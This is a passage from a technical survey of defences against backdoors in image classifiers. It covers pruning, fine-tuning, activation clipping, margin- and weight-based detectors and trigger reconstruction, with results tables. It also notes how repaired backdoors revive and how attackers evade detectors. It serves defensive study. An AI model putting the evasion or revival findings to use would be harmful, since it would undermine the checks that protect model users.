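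### Why fine-tuning follows pruning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network, usually in small steps and on a small amount of data. It seems an obvious way to remove a backdoor, but clean images may not affect the neurons that matter. Take a neuron with output a = max(0, w · x + b), where x is its input. If L is the network's error, the gradient that training uses to adjust w is

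∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) x if w · x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the weights of a neuron that is inactive on every clean image, because its gradient is zero. Pruning removes these neurons first. Fine-tuning can then change the neurons that respond to both clean images and the trigger, and recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

Liu and colleagues tested the two steps separately and then together on networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The table shows attack success rates.

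| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

With both steps, clean accuracy stayed the same on faces, fell by 0.2 percentage points on digits and rose from 84.9% to 87.3% on signs. The sign backdoor still had a success rate of 29%, measured as the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys. This is partly because the backdoor was untargeted, which makes the attacker's task easier.

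The result for faces shows that fine-tuning alone sometimes works, and later experiments suggest that the strength of the fine-tuning matters. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) repaired CIFAR-10 networks with 500 clean images, 1% of the training set. The results, averaged over six attacks, were as follows.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
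|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning in smaller steps | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning in larger steps | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Larger steps remove more of the backdoor, but they also damage features the network learned from far more data than the defender has. Fine-Pruning did worst against a faint pattern blended over the whole image, which still worked 65% of the time. Abbasi and colleagues add that backdoors made by editing the weights directly can survive fine-tuning.

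### Neurons that a small change can switch on

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the last row of the table, tests each neuron by changing its weights slightly. The perturbed output is

h = φ((1 + δ) w · x + (1 + ξ) b)

where δ and ξ may be at most ε in either direction. Suppose that for some clean image w · x is 2 and b is −2.1. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.1, the weights can grow by 10% and the bias can shrink by 10%, which gives 2.2 − 1.89 = 0.31. The neuron is now active without a trigger. If it strongly raises the score of the target class, the network will start to assign clean images to that class.

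Wu and Wang observed this in practice when they searched for the changes within ±ε that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network at the same ε, and most of the wrong answers were the target class. This links the first two properties in the table at the start of this section, because a backdoor neuron can be inactive on clean images and still need only a small change to become active.

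To decide what to prune, the method gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1, and the method adjusts them to minimise

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here L is the error on clean images, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by its own factor, and the maximum is over all δ and ξ within ±ε. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second is large if some small change can still cause many errors, so the masks of the neurons responsible shrink. Finally, the defender prunes every neuron with a mask below a threshold, which was 0.2 in these tests, and does no fine-tuning afterward.

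The method needs few images because it learns only the masks, and the network had 4,810 masks compared with 11 million weights. Without the second term, no mask came close to zero, and pruning enough neurons to stop the backdoor also removed neurons that the network needed.

Sensitivity is an imperfect guide because clean networks have sensitive neurons too. With a large ε, searching more thoroughly for harmful changes weakened the defence. Against the blended pattern, the attack success rate rose from 0.5% with one search step to 31.3% with ten, because too many neurons looked suspicious. The choice of layer to prune also matters. In a small digit classifier, pruning two neurons in the second layer reduced attack success to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%, while pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.5%.

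### Channels that can amplify a small change

A small trigger must change the network's answer on almost any image, so some channels should react strongly to small changes in their input. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, estimated this from the weights alone. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number K for which

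‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If K is 3, moving an image by a distance of 0.5 changes the output by at most 1.5. Computing K exactly for a channel deep in a network is hard, but it cannot exceed

‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

where wₖ holds the channel's own weights, and σ(W) is the most by which a layer's weights W can stretch any input. The factors for the earlier layers are the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. In practice, Channel Lipschitz Pruning arranges each channel's weights as a matrix, calculates σ for it, and prunes the channel if the result exceeds the layer's mean by more than u standard deviations.

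Suppose a layer has 64 channels. In 63 of them σ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and in the last it is 2. The mean over all 64 is 1.02 and the standard deviation 0.16, so with u = 3 the cut-off is 1.49 and the method prunes the last channel. If σ were 2 in eight channels, they would raise the cut-off to 2.16 and the method would prune none of them. A cut-off based on the median, like the anomaly index in SCAn, would still find them.

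To check that the bound is related to backdoors, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's output changes when they add the trigger to an image. In a *BadNets* network, most of the channels with extreme changes also had unusually high bounds. A defender without the trigger cannot measure this change directly, so *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tries to reconstruct it.

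On CIFAR-10, Channel Lipschitz Pruning reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The method took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, with 500 clean images, Fine-Pruning left an average attack success rate of 39.3% and Adversarial Neuron Pruning left 18.2%. These comparison figures may be unreliable, because the results for Adversarial Neuron Pruning on three of the seven attacks match those of another defence to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

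The defender must also choose u. The researchers used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and found that about 9 was best for one other network design. They could measure the attack success rate when they compared these values, but a defender can measure only clean accuracy, which shows when u is too low but not when it is too high.

### Neurons with two patterns of response

In the same year, *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, by Zheng, Tang and colleagues, examined neurons' values before the network replaces negatives with zero. Across many images, an ordinary neuron's values roughly follow a single bell curve, with or without the trigger. A backdoor neuron's values form two separate bell curves, one for clean images and one for poisoned images.

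A defender who has the poisoned training set can detect the mixture through its entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy. The method therefore rescales each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and prunes the neurons whose values have unusually low entropy. Unlike the clustering methods in the previous section, it repairs the network without first identifying the poisoned images.

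A defender without the training set can use a record that many networks keep. Batch normalisation rescales the values in each channel, using a mean and variance that the network stores during training. If the training data contained poisoned images, the stored values describe clean and poisoned images together. The defender measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and compares them with the stored values μ̃ and σ̃, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves:

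D = ln(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / 2σ̃² − ½

D is zero when the two pairs of values agree. Suppose a neuron's value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and the 10% of training images that are poisoned shift it by 6. The stored mean is then 0.6 and the stored variance 4.24, which gives D = 0.38. A shift of 1 gives D = 0.006. The method prunes neurons whose D is far above the average for their layer.

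On CIFAR-10, this method reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.3% to 3.2%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points. Ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. A trigger that imitates reflections was harder to remove, and on Tiny ImageNet it still worked 24% of the time.

The comparison depends on how the backdoor got into the network. Zheng and colleagues tested only poisoned training data. Someone who edits the weights after training may leave the stored values unchanged, and those values would then carry no trace of a poisoned training set.

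### Removing the normal behaviour first

The clean images a defender holds say little about the backdoor but a lot about normal behaviour. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, used them to suppress the normal behaviour so that the backdoor stands out:

1. Train the network to make more errors on clean images, until its accuracy is no better than guessing. This mostly alters the neurons that handle clean images.
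2. Keep the altered weights fixed and give each filter a mask between 0 and 1. Adjust the masks to restore accuracy on the same images.
3. Return to the original network and prune the filters whose masks have fallen close to zero.

The second step must be coarser than the first. If it could adjust every weight, it would reverse the damage and reveal nothing about the backdoor. Because it can only scale down whole filters, it has to compensate for the lost features with what remains. In the experiments, it mostly scaled down the filters that respond to the trigger. Of the combinations of fine and coarse steps that Li and colleagues tested, only this one removed the backdoor effectively. Adjusting the masks without first damaging the network did not lower the attack success rate.

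With 500 clean images on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate of twelve attacks from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. The average attack success rate was 14.3% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 56.5% after Fine-Pruning. Pruning 41 neurons lowered the success rate of a *BadNets* backdoor from 100% to 0.2%.

More clean data can make the result worse. When Li and colleagues used ten times as many clean images, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. They suggest that the method then prunes clean neurons by accident. The method also works poorly when 1% or less of the training data is poisoned, and on compact networks such as EfficientNet, where stopping the backdoor reduces accuracy too much.

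The damaged network from step 1 tends to assign every clean image to the target class, so it also reveals which class the attacker chose. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) makes creating such a network a general first stage. It produces a version of the network that keeps almost all of the backdoor and little of the normal behaviour, then passes it to methods that detect backdoored models, find images with triggers or remove the backdoor. Its tests covered ten attacks on images and six on text.

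### When backdoor and normal behaviour share neurons

Li and colleagues had to prune between 28 and 155 neurons for each of the twelve attacks, and more elaborate triggers generally required more. The attack that required the most was designed to make backdoor features resemble clean ones. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 199 neurons from that network and lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 82.0%, yet the backdoor still worked on 74.8% of images. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1.8%, with a clean accuracy of 90.9%. So pruning can still work when backdoor and clean features share neurons, but the choice of neurons matters much more.

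Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can make clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons, so that pruning alone fails. Fine-tuning on clean images helps because these images activate the shared neurons, allowing the neurons' weights to change. Pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the attack success rate to 0% on faces and 37% on traffic signs.

They also pointed out that a trigger can use shared neurons either by suppressing ones that are normally active or by making them respond more strongly than they do to clean images. Average activations over clean images reveal neither effect. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 networks and found that the backdoor neurons had much higher activations on the poisoned ones. Instead of pruning such a neuron, a defender can keep it and clip its activation at the highest normal level.

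### Backdoors that return after removal

All of these results evaluate the repair by the attack success rate immediately afterward. A low rate shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by briefly training repaired networks further on a small set of images, most of them clean but a few with the trigger and the target label.

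Training with a few new poisoned images quickly restored the backdoor after every practical repair method tested. Networks repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning regained about 82% attack success on average, and those repaired with a leading fine-tuning method about 85%. The same training had little effect on networks that had never had a backdoor, so the poisoned images were too few to create one and must have revived something the repair had left behind.

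This does not show that fine-tuning on clean images brings a backdoor back. The danger is greatest for an owner who keeps updating a repaired network with data from a source an attacker can reach. Min and colleagues also found that an attacker could reactivate many of the backdoors without changing the network's weights.

Fine-tuning a network on images with the real trigger and correct labels did produce a lasting repair. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the additional training. A defender seldom has the real trigger, but the result shows that lasting removal is possible without training a new network.

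To see what made the difference, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁

The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the repaired one at t = 1. For the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20% when t fell below 0.5. For the repair that used the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or less until t fell below 0.2. The ordinary repairs had stopped as soon as the trigger failed, at a point where a little training could restore the backdoor.

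Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the network further from the backdoored weights W₀. It trains on clean images with a reconstructed trigger added, keeping their correct labels. At each step, it temporarily moves the weights W part way back towards W₀, calculates the gradient there and applies it to W. The backdoor is still partly active at that point, so training continues to counter it even after the trigger has stopped working at W.

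| Dataset | Attack success before repair | After repair | After the additional training | Clean accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 94.6% → 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 78.8% → 75.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.6% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 73.1% → 68.2% |

The backdoors mostly stayed inactive, but on Tiny ImageNet the repair lowered accuracy by nearly five percentage points, and one backdoor recovered to 14%. Moving further back towards W₀ at each step makes the repair more durable but lowers accuracy more. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the distance that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed minimum, since the defender can measure clean accuracy.

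Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler option in 2018, adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but they did not test how much noise would remove the backdoor. With enough noise, this amounts to training from scratch, which an architectural backdoor can survive. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which one such backdoor still worked on 96.2% of images after complete retraining.

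## Finding a target class by its abnormal activations, margins or weights

Pruning depends on finding the right neurons. A defender can instead look for the target class, assuming that a targeted backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. The trigger has to outweigh everything in the image that points to the true class, so the network must be able to score the target class exceptionally far above the others. A defender can check the finished network for this without the trigger or any poisoned images.

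Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, illustrate the premise with a linear classifier, where the logit of class c is g_c(x) = w_c · x. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Suppose the classifier gives every training image its label with a margin of at least τ. For a clean picture x of a cat, this means

g_cat(x) − g_dog(x) ≥ τ

If the training set also contains this picture with a trigger v added and the label "dog", then

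g_dog(x + v) − g_cat(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

g_dog(v) − g_cat(v) ≥ 2τ

The trigger by itself therefore favours "dog" over "cat" by at least twice the margin required of ordinary images. This argument sets no upper limit on the margins of clean classes, so it does not guarantee that the target class stands out. Wang and colleagues expect it to stand out in practice because the network overfits to the trigger. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, whereas birds, for example, differ in species, angle and lighting.

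### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tests single neurons for the same effect. It runs a clean image through the network, sets one neuron's activation to a series of levels and records how the logits change. If raising the activation greatly increases the score of one class whatever the image shows, the neuron may belong to a backdoor.

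Suppose a neuron's activation normally lies between 0 and 2, and the "dog" logit depends on it with a weight of 1.5. With the neuron at 0, a picture of a cat gets a logit of 9 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". Raising the neuron to 2 lifts "dog" to 6, so the network still answers "cat", but raising it to 10 lifts "dog" to 18 and changes the answer to "dog". A neuron that the network uses to recognise real dogs might have a similar effect, so ABS then tries to construct a trigger that activates the suspect neuron.

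The method needs only one image per class. In the original experiments it detected over 90% of backdoored networks in most settings, but it did worse in later tests with other triggers.

### The largest margin each class can reach

MM-BD, short for maximum-margin backdoor detection, examines the logits instead of individual neurons. For each class c, it searches for the image that gives the class its largest lead:

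r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max g_k(x), k ≠ c]

The image x can have any valid pixel values and usually doesn't look like anything recognisable. The method needs no clean images. It starts from an image of random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the margin. This search can stop at a local maximum, so the method repeats it from 30 random starts and keeps the largest margin.

Maximising the logit alone would be less reliable. In a clean Tiny ImageNet network, an image optimised for "plunger" also gave "drumstick" a high logit, so the margin for "plunger" was small. Many classes have a close neighbour, so a class without one could look like an outlier.

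To decide whether the largest margin, r_max, is abnormal, MM-BD fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of all the other classes. If H(r) is the probability that a value from this curve is below r, and there are K classes, then

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

The method reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target. The exponent is needed because the largest of many ordinary values is often large. If H(r_max) is 0.999, the method reports a backdoor with ten classes (p = 0.009) but not with 200 (p = 0.18).

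Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using 30 networks for each row below. A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target class. The chessboard trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

| Network | ABS correct | MM-BD correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on all other classes | 96.7% | 100% |
| Patch that works on one class | 46.7% | 90.0% |
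| Chessboard that works on all other classes | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| Chessboard that works on one class | 26.7% | 86.7% |
| No backdoor | 93.3% | 86.7% |

ABS assumes that the trigger works on many classes, so it has difficulty with triggers that work on only one. The chessboard may also be hard for it to detect because such a faint pattern seems to change many neurons slightly rather than a few greatly.

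MM-BD raised false alarms on 13% of clean CIFAR-10 networks, although its threshold should allow only 5%. With ten classes, it has only nine values for estimating what is normal. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. MM-BD raised no false alarms on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes.

### Clipping abnormal activations

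Instead of pruning neurons, a defender can limit how large their activations may become. Activation clipping replaces each activation a with

min(a, z)

where z is an upper bound. All activations in a channel share one bound. Suppose a channel stays below 3 on clean images, rises to 12 with the trigger and raises the target logit with a weight of 2. A bound of 3 lowers the trigger's contribution from 24 to 6 and leaves the clean images unaffected.

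The difficulty is choosing the bounds for thousands of channels at once. The *MM-BD* paper does this by minimising

average of (ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x))² + λ Σ ‖z_l‖

Here g and ḡ are the logits before and after clipping, the average is over clean images and classes, and z_l lists the bounds in layer l. The first term keeps the network's output on clean images the same, and the second pushes the bounds down. The bounds start high enough to have no effect, and the weights do not change. The method increases λ while the clipped network classifies at least 95% of the clean images correctly, and reduces it when accuracy falls below that.

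On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues clipped the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers. This stopped patch triggers but not the chessboard trigger, whose activations were only slightly larger than normal. The following year, *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the second term with the largest margins that the clipped network can still produce. The bounds then fall where they reduce these margins, not simply where activations are large. This version can clip every internal layer. A related paper, *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023), specifies that the bounds on a convolutional layer apply after its pooling operation.

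The results below are for CIFAR-10, with 50 clean images per class.

| Defence | Attack success, patch | Attack success, chessboard | Clean accuracy, patch network | Clean accuracy, network without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Original clipping | 1.5% | 81.8% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Margin-based clipping | 2.2% | 26.2% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Margin-based clipping, comparing both networks | 0.1% | 0.5% | 89.4% | 89.0% |

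The third row's chessboard figure is an average over networks whose results differ widely. In the last row, the defender runs the original network alongside the clipped one. If clipping changes the answer or reduces the margin abnormally, the defender treats the image as having a trigger and uses the clipped network's answer.

A defender who clips a network without knowing whether it has a backdoor therefore loses between two and four percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five clean images per class, margin-based clipping lowered the accuracy of networks without a backdoor from 94.9% to 90.1% on German traffic signs, but only from 57.9% to 57.4% on Tiny ImageNet. It took about 274 seconds per CIFAR-10 network, compared with 25 for the original method.

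These methods all need a clean reference set. *PAD-FT* (2024) selects images that appear clean from the poisoned training set and uses them to set the bounds, so a defender who has that training set doesn't need a separate clean one.

### Clean classes that stand out

A class can have a large margin without being a target. A network trained on many more images of trucks than of any other class may become overconfident about trucks. Wang and colleagues tested this on clean CIFAR-10 networks by increasing the number of truck images while keeping every other class at 1,000. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. Training for too long can also produce abnormally large margins. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a clean network using an added objective that favored a large margin for one class. Its accuracy was a normal 91.4%, but MM-BD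 flagged it with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹.

A distinctive clean class can also hide a real target. Suppose the target class reaches a margin of 27, with 12 from its natural features and 15 from the trigger, while a clean class reaches 28 from natural features alone. The target is then not an outlier. If the defender could remove the natural part, the margins would be 15 for the target and 0 for the clean class.

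Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, developed a way to do this. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Run about ten clean images of the class through the network and record their activations in the last convolutional layer.
2. Learn a mask v, with a value between 0 and 1 for each activation. The network should still recognise the class from the activations multiplied by v, but not from the same activations multiplied by 1 − v. The mask then marks the class's natural features.
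3. Search for the image with the largest margin, as in MM-BD, but subtract a penalty if its activations resemble those natural features.

The third step maximises

g_c(x) − max g_k(x) − λ C_c(x)

where C_c(x) is the average cosine similarity between the activations of x and the masked activations of the clean images, with negative values counted as zero. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles, hence "orthogonalization". The search therefore favours images that reach the class by some other route, such as a trigger. The test for an outlier is the same as before. The penalty can also be added to other detectors, including Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers.

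Yang and colleagues made detection difficult by using close to the minimum poison needed for a working backdoor. For the patch, this was 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 1% in the original MM-BD tests. The table shows the percentage of correct results.

| CIFAR-10 network | MM-BD | With orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 86% | 96% |
| Patch, works on all other classes | 82% | 92% |
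| Patch, works on one class | 66% | 96% |
| Chessboard, works on one class | 32% | 78% |
| Poisoned images keep their correct labels | 30% | 76% |
| Trigger reduces the number of colours | 0% | 36% |
| Warping, works on one class | 0% | 20% |

Each figure comes from ten networks tested five times, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The improvement is consistent, though. The method also reduced false alarms, from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on a 40-class version of Tiny ImageNet. It needs several clean images per class, and with only one, false alarms on CIFAR-10 rose to 30%.

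The method works best if the trigger produces activations unlike the target class's natural features. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the similarity between the two was low for most triggers. The trigger that reduces the number of colours was an exception, with a similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.73 between clean images of the target class. This may partly explain why it was hard to detect. When 10% of the training set was poisoned, though, the method's detection rate for this trigger rose to 88%, and even plain MM-BD reached 66%.

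### Reading only the final layer

In May 2026, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, presented DFBScanner, which does not run the network at all. The final layer computes the logit of class i as

w_i · f + b_i

where f holds the features that reach this layer. When the network trains on a poisoned image, the gradient of the error with respect to the target class's weights is (p − 1)f, where p is the probability the network currently gives that class. Since p is below 1, each training step adds a positive multiple of f to the weights. Large trigger features can therefore leave the target class with unusually large weights.

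Yu and colleagues found that this doesn't happen in every network. In some, the target's constant b rose instead, and in others only the spread of its weights changed. DFBScanner therefore uses up to 62 indicators for each class. They include 12 basic measures, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the constant and the similarity to other classes' weights. The rest are mostly measures of how far each class lies from the others on those 12.

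The method averages the selected indicators into one score per class and compares these scores with the average scores of clean networks of the same design. A cosine similarity below a threshold indicates a backdoor, and the class with the highest score is the suspected target. Suppose clean networks with four classes average 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. A network scoring 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 has a similarity of 0.996, while one scoring 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4 has a similarity of 0.93.

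Yu and colleagues built 5,124 backdoored networks and 382 clean ones, covering twelve architectures and four datasets. They compared detectors on 1,200 of the backdoored networks and 210 of the clean ones.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 38.7% | 21.4% | 456 seconds |
| Average final-layer weight only | 64.1% | 11.4% | 0.2 milliseconds |
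| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1 millisecond |

On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored networks and all 382 clean ones, DFBScanner's true positive rate was still 97.2%, but its false positive rate rose to 4.2%. At these rates, if 1% of a company's downloaded models had backdoors, only about 19% of alarms would be correct. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner found all backdoors in two architectures but only 66% in a small convolutional network, possibly because that network's several fully connected layers spread the anomaly out.

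MM-BD did much worse in Yu and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, which they attribute to their wider range of architectures and triggers. The amount of poison doesn't explain the drop, because they poisoned 10% of the training data. Their networks were also trained differently from those of Wang and Yang, and none of the papers isolates the effect of this difference. A margin test validated on one kind of network may therefore not work on another.

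DFBScanner had the advantage of a separate collection of 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks, which Yu and colleagues used to choose its indicators and thresholds for each design. It needs no images, but it does need other networks as examples. Choosing the indicators and thresholds with only half the types of attack had little effect on the results. In another test, the defender had no such collection and looked for outliers among a batch of mostly clean downloaded networks. With three backdoored networks for each design, DFBScanner found 51 of 54 and raised no false alarms.

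DFBScanner also detected all 40 backdoors that the researchers made by flipping bits in a trained network's memory, while MM-BD detected 17. Such attacks usually alter the final layer, which DFBScanner examines. Attackers who controlled training and knew the defence could evade both detectors in many cases, usually with some loss of accuracy or attack success.

### Several target classes, or none

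If every class is a target, MM-BD's outlier test fails for the same reason as SCAn's anomaly index, but the margins are still abnormal. Wang and colleagues built ten CIFAR-10 networks in which each class was the target for images from one other class, and their margins were almost completely separate from those of clean networks. A defender who has clean networks for comparison could therefore set a fixed threshold on the margin.

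DFBScanner already makes such a comparison, and it recognised all 120 networks of this kind in its tests. Clipping doesn't require knowing the number of targets either. The original method lowered the average attack success rate in the ten CIFAR-10 networks to 1.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.3%.

These detectors look for a target class, which an untargeted backdoor does not have. Its trigger can cause errors by lowering the score of the correct class, and the wrong answers may be spread over many classes, so no class needs to have an unusually large margin or unusual final-layer weights. The detectors might still work if most of the errors fell in one class, but the tests of MM-BD, orthogonalization and DFBScanner did not include untargeted backdoors.

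Clipping is more likely to work, because it limits large activations whichever class they favour. For example, bounds set on clean images should restrict the neurons that seemed specific to the trigger in the untargeted *BadNets* traffic sign network. The clipping experiments did not test this, and clipping would not help if the trigger worked by suppressing activations.

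## Finding a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

MM-BD and DFBScanner can identify a suspected target class but do not show what the trigger looks like. In trigger inversion, the defender tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network and a clean reference set. The defender can then look at the reconstruction, test it on new images and use it to repair the network.

Most such methods build on the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced. Let δ(c) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network answer c when added to any image. If a backdoor has the trigger T and the target class t, then

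δ(t) ≤ |T|

because adding the trigger is one such change. Reaching a clean class usually takes a much larger change, so a class that an unusually small change can reach is suspect.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

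x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. If a pixel has a brightness of 100, a mask value of 0.8 and a pattern value of 250, it becomes 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 250 = 220. Intermediate values let the search change the mask gradually.

For each class c, the method adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise

ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ|m|

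over the clean images, while the network's weights stay fixed. The first term is the network's error if c were the right answer for every image. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large triggers. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the images to c.

The search takes longer for networks with more classes. For a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, it took 5.2 hours. This fell to 1.3 hours when the researchers completed the search only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others, and stopped early for the rest.

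### The anomaly index

The search returns a mask for every class, even in a clean network, so the defender has to decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse calculates

anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. For a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

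Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 60, 62, 58, 65, 70, 55, 61, 59, 63 and 12. The median is 60.5. The median distance from it is 2.5, which gives a scaled deviation of about 3.7. The last class is 48.5 below the median, so its index is about 13, and the method flags it. The class at 70 has an index of 2.6, which also exceeds the threshold of 2, but the method doesn't flag it because a large mask means the class is hard to reach.

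With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, which the small mask itself distorts, the last class would score only 2.9.

A threshold of 2 is fairly low. If clean mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would be flagged by chance, causing a false alarm in roughly one in five clean networks with ten classes. The original tests produced no false alarms in six clean networks, but in the backdoored network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 clean classes as well as the target.

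### Repairing the network with the reconstructed trigger

All six backdoored networks had an index above 3. Four had a *BadNets* backdoor with a small white square as the trigger, and the reconstruction appeared in the same place. The other two had triggers designed to strongly activate particular neurons. One of these triggers was a large square, and its reconstruction appeared in a different place, with a mask less than a tenth of the trigger's size. The search finds the smallest pattern that sets off the backdoor, which may differ from the attacker's trigger.

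To remove the backdoor, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger, a method they call unlearning. For most networks, they took an unpoisoned tenth of the original training images, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, and kept the correct labels. They then trained the network for one pass through the images. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on clean images alone.

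| Network | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Faces, large square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
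| Faces, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

In the first four networks, nearly all of the improvement came from the reconstructed trigger. Accuracy rose in the last two because planting the backdoor had lowered it.

The researchers also used the reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to prune. In the large-square network, pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer lowered the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender can measure only the first figure and would wrongly conclude that the repair had mostly worked. The researchers tested the networks only immediately after the repair, so the results do not show whether a little more training would bring the backdoors back, as Min and colleagues found it did after other repairs.

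### Large patches and misleading patterns

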